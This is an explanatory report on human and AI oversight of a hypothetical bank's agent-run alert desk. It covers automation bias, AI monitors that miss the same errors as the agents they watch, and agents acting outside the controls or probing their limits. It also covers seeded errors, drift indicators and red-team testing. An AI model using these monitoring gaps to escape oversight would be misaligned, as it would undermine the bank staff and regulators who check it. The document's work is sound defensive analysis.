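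Job experience may not stop reviewers from making less effort when the AI is good. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at Jobindex, describes an older experiment on AI-assisted recruiting. Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones. Researchers call this "falling asleep at the wheel", because good AI gives people less reason to make an effort.

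The evidence is more encouraging when experts work in their own field. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the few similar studies that did find bias reported much weaker effects. The survey suggests that many online participants had no incentive to review the advice properly because they earned more by finishing quickly.

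None of these experiments tested bank investigators, so they don't show what the catch rate would be at the alert desk. The bank's analysts are experts doing their own job, which should help them. But a target of 25 files a day gives them much the same reason to hurry as online workers have, and executives control that target.

### Minutes per file and faults caught

The figure of 19 minutes per file doesn't account for the time analysts spend on meetings, training and email. If each of the 20 analysts has 140 hours a month for reviewing files, together they have 2,800 hours, or 168,000 minutes. At 10,000 files a month, they would have 16.8 minutes for each file.

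Suppose also that a full review, in which the analyst opens some of the original records, takes 15 minutes. The desk can then review every file with 300 hours left over.

Agents can prepare 30,000 files almost as easily as 10,000, so the volume might triple if the bank made its monitoring software more sensitive or bought a competitor. Analysts would then have 5.6 minutes per file. If they still took 15 minutes for a full review, they could complete 11,200 files, or 37%. The other 18,800 would have to wait or go through with no real check, even though the bank would still have a human in the loop on paper.

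The effect of a rushed review depends on how many faults the analysts catch. If the checking agent misses the same kinds of faults as the other agents, 611 faulty files reach the analysts in a normal month.

| Share of faulty files that analysts catch | Faulty files caught | Faulty files that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 367 | 244 |
| 20% | 122 | 489 |

Both rates are illustrative, and some of these faults would not change the decision. Still, the difference of 245 files a month is larger than the 200 reports the desk normally makes.

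Better agents might not reduce the number of faulty files that get through. Suppose the bank upgrades its agents so that only 300 faulty files reach the analysts, and the analysts then relax, as the experienced recruiters did. If their catch rate fell from 60% to 20%, they would miss 240 faulty files, almost exactly as many as before. The bank could still accurately report that the agents' errors had halved, even though the review was letting through about the same number of faulty files.

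Replacing the checking agent can leave fewer faulty files than pressing the analysts to concentrate. The checker that makes different mistakes lets 175 faulty files through. Inattentive analysts who caught 20% of those would leave 140, fewer than the 244 that attentive analysts leave with the weaker checker. This assumes that the remaining faults are equally easy for analysts to spot in both cases. In practice, analysts would probably struggle most with missing records, because they read the same file as the checking agent.

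### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities firm meant to sell $58 million of shares. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for the value. This created an instruction to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows in unusual detail how a person can go through several checks without reviewing anything.

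The trader looked at a figure on the screen before continuing. It should have been the number of units multiplied by the market price, but the price feed was unavailable, so the software used minus one as the price and displayed minus 58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could override all the "soft" warnings with one click, and did. One of them was about the total value of the order, but it did not show the amount because market data was missing. "Hard" blocks, which traders could not override, removed $248 billion of the order. A final window showed that about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

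The people watching the trades did not stop the order either. The team that normally monitored internal orders was on leave. The team covering for it mainly looked after outside clients and did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

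About 11 minutes after placing the order, the trader checked a separate system that measured the firm's risk and found the mistake. The system showed a negative position of $800 million, growing quickly, instead of a holding worth just over $1 billion. Before the trader could cancel the order, the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares briefly fell by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two British regulators fined it £61.6 million in total.

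The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) says traders could easily "click through" the warnings. It also criticises Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following an order through all of them. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of such orders since 2013, and the Financial Conduct Authority concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident.

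The alert desk could easily repeat the problem of the 711 warnings. If the checking agent attached ten cautions to every file, analysts would receive 250 a day and learn to skip them. The bank could limit cautions to those that might change the decision, and show each one beside the fact it concerns. For the most serious problems, it could copy the hard block. For example, the software could refuse to close an alert when the records agent had failed to reach one of its sources.

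The trader was checking their own work, while the analysts check someone else's, so the comparison is imperfect. But the trader noticed the error only on a screen that did not depend on the faulty figure, which is a good reason to let analysts view the records directly rather than through the agents.

### Asking for the analyst's view first

One way to reduce over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence for this and other "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt the habit of accepting an answer. In an experiment published in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the AI's answer did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a bank that chose software based on analysts' preferences might reject the most useful version.

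At the alert desk, the analyst could review the alert, the payments and the list of related accounts, and choose "close", "report" or "unsure" before seeing the drafting agent's recommendation. If the recommendation differed from that choice, the analyst would have to explain the final decision. This would help the analyst catch a bad recommendation based on good records, but not a missing record, unless the information shown at the start came from a source other than the records agent.

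Explanations are a less reliable remedy. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A fluent paragraph about why the café looks suspicious could therefore increase analysts' trust without improving their accuracy. A link from "cash deposits have tripled" to the monthly totals would let them check the claim in seconds.

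If an initial judgement takes two minutes, making one on every file would take 333 hours a month, but the desk has only 300 hours to spare. The bank could ask for one only on the riskier half of the files, which would take 167 hours.

### Keeping skills alive

The Financial Stability Board's final report names workforce deskilling, the loss of skills that staff no longer use, among the risks of AI, according to DIGIT. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall, but a bank should not assume that its analysts' skills will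 survive years of disuse.

New staff may never acquire the skills. Recent research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that people given fluent AI assistance felt a strong sense of understanding but learned the least. If five of the bank's 20 analysts left each year, then after three years as many as 15 might never have investigated an alert without agents, yet the bank would rely on them when Model A failed.

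De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues include preserving human competence among the six capabilities in their architecture, alongside more technical ones such as monitoring and containment. The simplest way to do this is to have each analyst investigate five real alerts a month from scratch, without seeing the agents' file. At an hour each, the 100 investigations would take 100 hours but save 25 hours of ordinary review, adding 75 hours of work. Comparing the results with the agents' files would also show what the agents had missed. Real alerts rarely include every kind of fault, so the bank could add practice cases with known errors and discuss the answers with the analysts afterwards.

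Rotation addresses lapses in attention. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a dial for rare signals and found that they missed more after about half an hour. Reviewing files is more varied than watching a dial, but faults are similarly rare. At 611 faults a month, an analyst sees one or two a day among 25 files. The bank could have analysts alternate between reviewing files, investigating alerts from the beginning and checking closed cases. It could also change which types of customer they handle, so that they do not grow used to one kind of file.

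Frequent rotation has a drawback, since an analyst who has spent two years on trade finance may spot things a newcomer would miss. The evidence for rotation also comes more from laboratory studies than from banks. A cautious bank could keep its specialists and rotate only their tasks.

Asking for a first view on half the files and running the 100 investigations would together take about 242 of the 300 spare hours. At 30,000 files a month there would be no spare hours, and a busy manager would probably cancel these activities first.

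### Reviewing fewer files properly

Analysts who cannot review everything could review some files fully and leave the rest. Any advantage over skimming all the files depends almost entirely on which ones they choose.

At 30,000 files a month, the number of faulty files reaching the analysts would also triple, to 1,833. If analysts skimmed every file for 5.6 minutes and caught 20% of the faults, they would find 367. If they fully reviewed 11,200 files chosen at random and caught 60% of the faults in them, they would find 411. The improvement is small because most of the faulty files would be among the 18,800 that nobody read. Closing those files unread would also need a board decision, since the bank's risk appetite does not allow agents to close alerts without an analyst.

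The bank could hire more people. Fully reviewing 30,000 files takes 7,500 hours a month, which would require 54 analysts instead of 20. At $100,000 each, the extra 34 would cost $3.4 million a year. The bank could also find out why the volume has tripled, and raise fewer alerts if most of the new ones are worthless. When executives say that human review cannot scale, directors should ask whether they mean it is impossible or it costs more than they want to spend.

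### Whether AI should monitor AI

Human review is impossible for some kinds of oversight. The Asian Banker reads the Financial Stability Board's draft as favouring human command of agents rather than case-by-case approval, because reviewing every decision does not scale. If each of the alert desk's four agents took 100 steps per case, they would take 4 million steps a month on 10,000 alerts. If the analysts spent all of their 2,800 hours reviewing those steps, they would have about two and a half seconds for each one and no time for the cases themselves.

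An AI monitor could read every step. It could also compare all the month's files and detect changes, such as the agents no longer finding linked accounts after an update. No single analyst would see enough files to spot that. Some financial authorities are already testing AI that assesses other AI, which the international body for securities regulators calls "AI as a judge".

But a monitor can miss the same errors as the agents it monitors. Suppose the bank uses a monitor to choose which 11,200 of the 30,000 files get a full review. The result depends on how many of the 1,833 faulty files it chooses.

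| How the bank chooses the 11,200 files | Faulty files among them | Faults the analysts catch at 60% | Faulty files that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 684 | 411 | 1,422 |
| A monitor that picks out 80% of the faulty files | 1,466 | 880 | 953 |
| A monitor that picks out 30% because it shares the agents' blind spots | 550 | 330 | 1,503 |

The poor monitor does worse than a random choice, which would include 37% of the faulty files. It classifies the agents' mistakes as correct and ranks those files as safe, so the analysts review fewer of them. These rates are again illustrative, but they show that adding an AI monitor can make the analysts' review less effective.

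People have blind spots too, and a bank can build its AI monitor on a different model with different evidence. That would help, though different models often learn from similar data, and the monitor may also trust its own sources too readily. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether AI models that audit software for security flaws rely too much on a scanning tool's assurances. Its remedies include making the model verify the evidence independently and commit to an answer first, much as researchers do with people.

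A second objection is about responsibility. The Financial Stability Board's draft allows machines to do most of the active monitoring in some cases, but says that firms and individuals remain accountable. Someone at the bank must therefore be able to tell whether the monitor works, which requires people who can still investigate an alert themselves. A bank that used AI monitoring to justify cutting its analysts would gradually lose the ability to check the monitor.

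AI monitoring is therefore much easier to defend for the agents' steps, which people could never have read, than for the final decisions, which people can read. At the alert desk, a monitor could track which records the agents open, check for sudden changes and flag files for closer review, while analysts continued to approve each closure and report. Some of this monitoring needs no AI. For example, the program that lists accounts with a shared director follows a fixed rule, so persuasive text in a file cannot change its result.

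The bank should also reserve some full reviews for files picked at random. If 1,000 of the 11,200 full reviews were of random files, about 61 of those files would be faulty and the analysts would catch about 37. If the analysts found faults just as often in the random files as in those the monitor chose, the monitor would not be helping them find faults, and the bank could stop using it to decide which files people read.

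## Reports and tests that show whether the process works

The hypothetical bank can use random reviews to learn whether its AI monitor helps, but it also needs evidence about the whole alert desk, and it cannot get that from the monthly totals. Under practice 9 of the Financial Stability Board's June draft, firms evaluate each use of AI through assessment, testing and continuing monitoring, and put more effort into the uses that matter most or carry the most risk.

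### What the board and the executives should see

American bank examiners now have a guide to what such reports might cover. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the agencies behind SR 26-2, issued the supervisory framework *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is its term for artificial intelligence, following a recent executive order. OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 excludes. The framework sets no requirements for banks, but a bank can use it to predict an examiner's questions.

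According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), internal reports may include the people accountable for each important use of AI, significant changes, exceptions to controls, incidents, remedies for customers and the results of assurance work. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Tracking rare events matters at the alert desk because only 2% of alerts lead to a report, so average performance would barely change if the desk missed several that should.

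Most of this detail belongs in the executives' report. Directors with a few minutes for the alert desk need about a page, which could cover:

- what the desk decided, by customer group, and what became of the alerts that analysts sent back last month
- how many wrong decisions a later check found, and how many decisions staff checked
- how many seeded errors, meaning known faults that the bank plants in files on purpose, the analysts caught
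- incidents, breaches of authority limits, and changes of model or supplier
- how many alerts have waited more than a month
- anything on the page that the head of compliance disputes.

The monthly totals record only an analyst's first decision, so they don't show when an alert is sent back, even if this happens three times. The last item gives directors a second source of information about the process. Without it, everything they read about the process would come from the chief operating officer, who owns it.

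The executives' report needs more measures, and each can mislead. The triggers below are starting points for the hypothetical desk, which would adjust them as it learned how much the figures normally vary.

| Measure | What it can hide | What should prompt a question |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes by customer group | Chance variation in small groups | A large group's share of reports doubles or halves |
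| Faults found after review | How hard staff looked | More faults per 100 files rechecked, or fewer files rechecked |
| Override rate | Whether analysts changed the right files | A move of half a percentage point either way |
| Catch rate on seeded errors | The kinds of error that analysts miss | 50 or fewer caught out of 100, if 60 is normal |
| Minutes per file | Files that analysts approved almost unread | More than 5% of files decided in under five minutes |
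| Breaches of authority limits | Actions that never pass through the controls | Any breach, or a jump in blocked attempts |
| Changes to models or suppliers | Updates that a supplier did not announce | Any change that went live without a test |
| Backlog | A few very old alerts, or hasty closures that shortened the queue | More alerts over a month old, or a shorter queue and fewer minutes per file |
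| Incidents | Problems that staff kept to themselves | A repeated cause, or three months without even a near miss |

For instance, an average of 16.8 minutes per file could mean that analysts spent about that long on every file, or that they spent nearly 23 minutes on each of 7,000 files and three minutes on each of the other 3,000.

Totals can hide changes between groups of customers in the same way. Suppose 2,000 of the month's alerts concern people who regularly send money to family abroad, and the desk usually reports 40 of them. If it reported 80 in one month, while reports on everyone else fell from 160 to 120, the total would still be 200. The increase would be a good reason to reread the 80 files, but it would not prove unfair treatment, because criminals may have started using such accounts.

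Zero breaches could mean that the agents kept within their limits or that they acted where the controls don't reach. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose measuring the share of actions that pass through the controls, and watching for agents that repeatedly come close to a limit. If the software blocked five of the records agent's requests last month and 60 this month, somebody should find out what changed, even though the agent has breached nothing.

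### What an override rate can prove

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that analysts change or reject. Suppose it is 2% at the hypothetical desk, or 200 files a month. The 800 alerts can go back with only 200 overrides because the drafting agent itself recommends most of the returns. An executive might present the 2% as a sign that the agents work well.

With the weaker checking agent, however, 611 of the 10,000 files that reach the analysts are faulty, or 6.1%. Even if every override corrected a faulty file, 411 would pass. The smallest possible share of faults that gets through is therefore:

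1 − (override rate ÷ fault rate) = 1 − (2 ÷ 6.1) ≈ 67%

So at least two-thirds of the faulty files pass. The true share is probably higher, because analysts also override some good files. If half of the 200 overrides were of good files, 511 of the 611 faulty files would pass, or 84%.

This calculation assumes that an analyst who finds a fault always changes or rejects the recommendation. But an analyst might correct a wrong date and still agree to close the alert, so the desk should count corrections separately from overrides.

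The same 2% override rate would be excellent if only 2% of files were faulty and the analysts had found them all. A high override rate doesn't show that analysts are careful either. If they rejected 611 files at random, their override rate would match the fault rate exactly, but they would catch only about 37 of the faulty files. To interpret the override rate, the bank needs to know how many files are faulty, which it can estimate by having experienced staff investigate a random sample from scratch.

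### Measuring the catch rate

Seeded errors give the bank a more direct measure because it knows where the faults are. Suppose internal audit seeds 100 files in a month and the analysts catch 60 of the errors. A different 100 would probably have given a slightly different result, and statisticians express that uncertainty as an interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.60 ± 0.10

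Here p is the share caught, n is the number of seeded errors, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If the bank repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

If analysts caught real faults at the same rate, they would miss about 306 of the 611 faulty files a month at 50% and about 183 at 70%. Because that difference is large, the board page should show the range as well as the 60%.

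Comparing two months is even harder. If analysts caught 60 errors in May and 50 in June, the difference could easily be chance, since chance is an unlikely explanation only when two tests of this size differ by about 14 percentage points or more. Seeding 400 errors a month would reduce the margin of error on a single result from ten points to five. But 400 full reviews of 15 minutes each would take 100 hours a month, and the desk has only about 58 hours left after its analysts record their first views and practise investigating by hand. The bank could instead combine four monthly tests of 100 errors, but it would then take longer to notice a sudden decline.

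A manager also shouldn't use the results to rank analysts. If 100 errors are divided among 20 analysts, each receives about five, and an analyst who catches three of five could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

The average can also hide a serious weakness. The 60 might consist of 45 out of 50 wrong totals and 15 out of 50 missing records. Missing records are the kind of fault that hid the building firm director's personal account, so the executives' report should separate the results by type of error.

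As with the checking agent, analysts may catch a tester's invented errors more easily than the ones the agents really make. The bank can instead collect real faults from earlier months and recreate them in new files. It can also plant them earlier in the process, which engineers call fault injection. For example, auditors could remove a linked account from 100 bundles of records before the analysis agent receives them. If the checking agent caught 10 of the omissions and the analysts caught 15 of the remaining 90, 75 would get through. With both checks missing so many, the best repair would probably be a wider search at the start.

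Somebody must withdraw each seeded file before the analyst's decision takes effect. Otherwise the bank could report an innocent customer because of a fact its auditors invented.

### Sampling the alerts that agents close

Seeding files for analysts cannot measure mistakes on alerts that no analyst reads. Suppose the hypothetical board had let agents close 4,000 alerts a month, 0.5% of those closures were wrong, and staff rechecked 300 of them at random. Each one would have a 99.5% chance of being right, so the chance that all 300 were right would be:

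0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

If 0.5% of closures were wrong, the executives could still truthfully report in 22% of months that staff had checked 300 closures and found no mistakes. Finding no mistakes in 300 closures shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean about 40 wrong closures a month. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake at the 0.5% rate, staff would have to check about 600.

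These figures also assume that staff recognise every wrong closure they recheck. If staff recognised only 60%, the chance of finding none in 300 rechecks would rise to 41%. A recheck should therefore start from the bank's records, not the agents' file.

The six-month scheme for the 1,000 simplest alerts a month has a stricter limit of 0.1% on its estimated error rate. One mistake in a sample of 300 gives an estimate of 0.33%, so finding even one would end the scheme, but staff could not conclude from a sample with no mistakes that the rate was within the limit. To be 95% confident that fewer than six of the 6,000 closures were wrong, they would need to check about 2,400 and find no mistakes.

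At an hour each, the investigations would take 2,400 hours, while not reviewing the 6,000 files would save analysts only 1,500. Before adopting a limit, directors should ask how many checks they would need to test it. The board could still run the scheme as an experiment, but it would be accepting weaker evidence than the 0.1% figure suggests.

### An indicator of drift

Rechecking and seeding find errors one file at a time. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose an additional measure that detects changes in the overall pattern of decisions, which they call M₂:

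M₂ = 1 − D(observed, expected) ÷ log 2

The bank first sorts decisions into categories and works out the share it expects in each. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the observed shares differ from the expected ones. To calculate it, a program averages the observed and expected shares in each category. For each set of shares, it then multiplies every share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that share to the category's average, and adds up the results. D is the mean of the two sums. D is at most log 2, or about 0.693, so M₂ runs from 0, when the two sets have no category in common, to 1, when they are identical.

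The researchers tested the indicator in a simulation with eight categories of action, one of them prohibited. They ran 200 episodes of 300 steps, half of them with no drift, and sampled 400 decisions at each step. In the drifting episodes, only the mix of permitted actions changed for the first 70 steps of drift. Prohibited actions then started to increase, and a violation occurred when they passed 10% of the total.

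One test compared M₂ with a simpler monitor that tracked only the prohibited actions, with both set to raise false alarms in no more than 5% of the normal episodes. M₂ warned a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for the simpler monitor. Both eventually identified every drifting episode.

Much of that head start comes from the design of the simulation, which included 70 steps in which the pattern was changing but the simpler monitor had nothing to detect. If prohibited actions had increased from the start, M₂ would have had little or no head start. According to the paper, the result applies only to this kind of drift and does not show that M₂ is better in general.

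At the alert desk, the indicator could easily give false comfort. Suppose the monthly outcomes changed like this:

| First decision | Expected month | Changed month | Change in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 9,000 (90%) | 9,400 (94%) | Up 4% |
| Sent back | 800 (8%) | 500 (5%) | Down 38% |
| Reported | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) | Down 50% |

The average shares are 92%, 6.5% and 1.5%, and D is 0.0028. Dividing D by 0.693 gives 0.0041, so M₂ is about 0.996. Reports to the authorities have halved, but a director who saw 0.996 on a scale that ends at 1 would probably assume that nothing had happened. M₂ stays high because it measures changes in the shares, and the share of alerts that led to a report fell by only one percentage point. Even if the desk closed all 10,000 alerts and reported nobody, M₂ would still be about 0.95.

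M₂ becomes useful once the bank knows which values are normal. If months differed only by chance, M₂ for 10,000 alerts would stay above about 0.9999 in 95% of months, and 0.996 would be a clear alarm. With a sample of 400 alerts, chance alone could lower M₂ to about 0.997, so 0.996 would be much less unusual. Real months also vary because of holidays, new customers and changes to the monitoring software. The bank should therefore calculate M₂ for a couple of years of past months and set the alarm from those results. An arbitrary threshold such as 0.95 would be almost useless here because it would miss a fall to 0.996.

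Directors should see the raw counts as well. If the desk normally reports 200 customers a month, the count would usually vary by chance between about 173 and 227, so directors would not need a formula to notice a fall to 100.

M₂ also misses changes within a category. When reports on customers who send money to family abroad doubled and other reports fell, the desk's totals stayed the same, so M₂ would be exactly 1. The bank could detect that change by treating each combination of group and decision as a separate category. That would not help if the desk reported the usual number of customers in each group but chose the wrong ones. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that M₂ can raise alarms over harmless changes or fail because the expected shares were wrong.

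If the bank replaced the expected shares every month with the previous month's results, a slow decline would never look unusual. The researchers keep the shares fixed while they evaluate the agents, and recommend that any bank that updates them keep the old version for auditors.

It is still unclear whether banks need M₂. The paper proposes testing it in production against simpler measures, including the population stability index, which lenders already use to detect changes in their customers. That index would be about 0.023 in the changed month, and analysts often treat anything below 0.1 as stable, so it could mislead directors in the same way. Another alternative, the cumulative-sum test, adds up small shortfalls over time. If monthly reports fell by three each month, the count in the eighth month would be 176, still within the normal range, but the desk would have filed 108 fewer reports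 than expected over the eight months. For a desk with three possible decisions, a chart of monthly reports and their cumulative shortfall would probably help directors more than M₂. M₂ may be more useful to technical staff who watch dozens of categories at once.

### Testing in stages and replaying past cases

A bank launching a process has no normal months to compare with, so it has to learn as much as it can beforehand. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that gradually increase the harm a failure could do. They combine simulations, data from real use, comparisons with a baseline and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. Because scientists don't understand language models well enough for any one of these methods to be conclusive, they look for several that agree.

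The amount of testing should depend on what could go wrong. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The alert desk's agents cannot move money, but their files influence decisions that the bank cannot easily undo, which justifies a full testing programme.

| Stage | What happens at the hypothetical desk | Who could suffer from a mistake | Reason to go back |
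|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agents work on invented cases, some with planted faults or attempts to manipulate them | Nobody | An agent gets past a limit |
| Replay | The agents work on past alerts | Nobody, if the data stay inside the bank | The process misses too many cases that staff reported |
| Parallel running | The agents prepare files for live alerts, but analysts decide without seeing them | Nobody directly | Staff cannot explain why the results differ |
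| Limited use | Analysts use the agents' files for 200 alerts a month, and a colleague investigates each one by hand | A few customers | Analysts catch fewer faults than the bank requires |
| Full use | The agents prepare all 10,000 files | Any customer with an alert | A trigger in the executives' report |

The bank should set the pass mark for each stage in writing before that stage starts. Otherwise, a team that is behind schedule can easily argue that a disappointing result is good enough.

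Replay is probably the most worthwhile of the five because the bank already has thousands of past alerts to use. But the agents must see the records as they stood on the day of the alert. If the records agent can retrieve a later note that the bank reported the customer, the process will seem far better at spotting suspicious activity than it is.

The choice of test cases also affects how precisely the bank can measure the success rate. A random sample of 1,000 past alerts would include only about 20 that led to a report. If the process recommended reporting 16 of them, its success rate would be 80%, with an interval from about 56% to 94%. If the bank instead chose 200 reported alerts and 800 closed ones, and the process found 160 of the 200, the rate would again be 80%, but the interval would narrow to about 74% to 86%. Staff would have to adjust the overall results before using them to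 predict a normal month, because this sample contains ten times the usual share of reported alerts.

Past decisions are also an imperfect standard for judging the agents. When the agents recommend reporting a customer whose alert an analyst closed, the agents may be wrong, or the analyst may have missed something. Experienced investigators should settle such disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agents. Some of the alerts on which the analysts and agents agreed also need a fresh investigation, since both could have missed the same linked account.

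Replay is also a convenient way to compare the four agents with a single agent and with the analysts' earlier work.

After launch, the bank can repeat the replay whenever a supplier changes Model A or an engineer changes an agent's instructions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues warn that fixes can fit the last incident too closely, so engineers should not see all the test cases. For example, if engineers widened the records agent's search after the building firm's case, the hidden cases could include accounts linked by a shared address instead of a shared director. The team would also need to check that the wider search had not made the files so long that analysts missed other things.

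Tests should cover the controls as well as the agents. The same researchers suggest measuring how long a control takes to contain a fault, how far the fault spreads in the meantime, and how often the control stops harmless work. A rule that pauses the desk within a minute of a fault could still be a bad one if it also pauses it twice a week for no reason, because staff would soon look for a way around the rule.

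### Auditing the whole process

Internal audit could audit the whole process, instead of one agent at a time, by starting with the final decisions and working backwards. It could choose 300 closed alerts at random, investigate each one from the bank's records, and compare its conclusions with the analysts'. This would take two people about a month at an hour per alert. If 1% of closures were wrong, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong closure.

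They would trace each wrong decision back through the agents to the point where the case went wrong. They would also check some reported customers, since a sample of only closures would never include an innocent person whom the bank had reported.

The auditors should also test the reports the board has been reading. They could ask who chose the seeded errors behind the 60% catch rate, whether anyone left out difficult ones, and whether analysts could recognise the planted files. For a few cases, they could ask staff to show which version of each agent handled the file and who approved the last change.

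De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want each control to leave a record, such as a log of escalations or a register of the times the bank restricted an agent, so that outsiders can judge whether the bank really governs its agents. They warn that a firm can produce all these records without exercising real control, and that an institution evaluating its own scheme has an incentive to find that it works. They want trials of their proposals to test hypotheses written in advance, involve outside academics who are free to publish whatever they find, and give regulators access to the raw records.

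A bank could use simpler versions of these safeguards in its audits. Its auditors could write down what would count as a failure before they see any results, and send their findings to the board's audit committee without letting the chief operating officer edit them. Every year or two, an outside firm that doesn't sell the bank its AI could repeat part of the work, which would be especially valuable if the bank's own auditors are still learning how agents work.

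If the executives' monthly report showed that analysts caught 60 of 100 seeded errors, but analysts caught only 40 of 100 in the auditors' test, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The board should rely on the lower figure until the chief operating officer can explain the gap.
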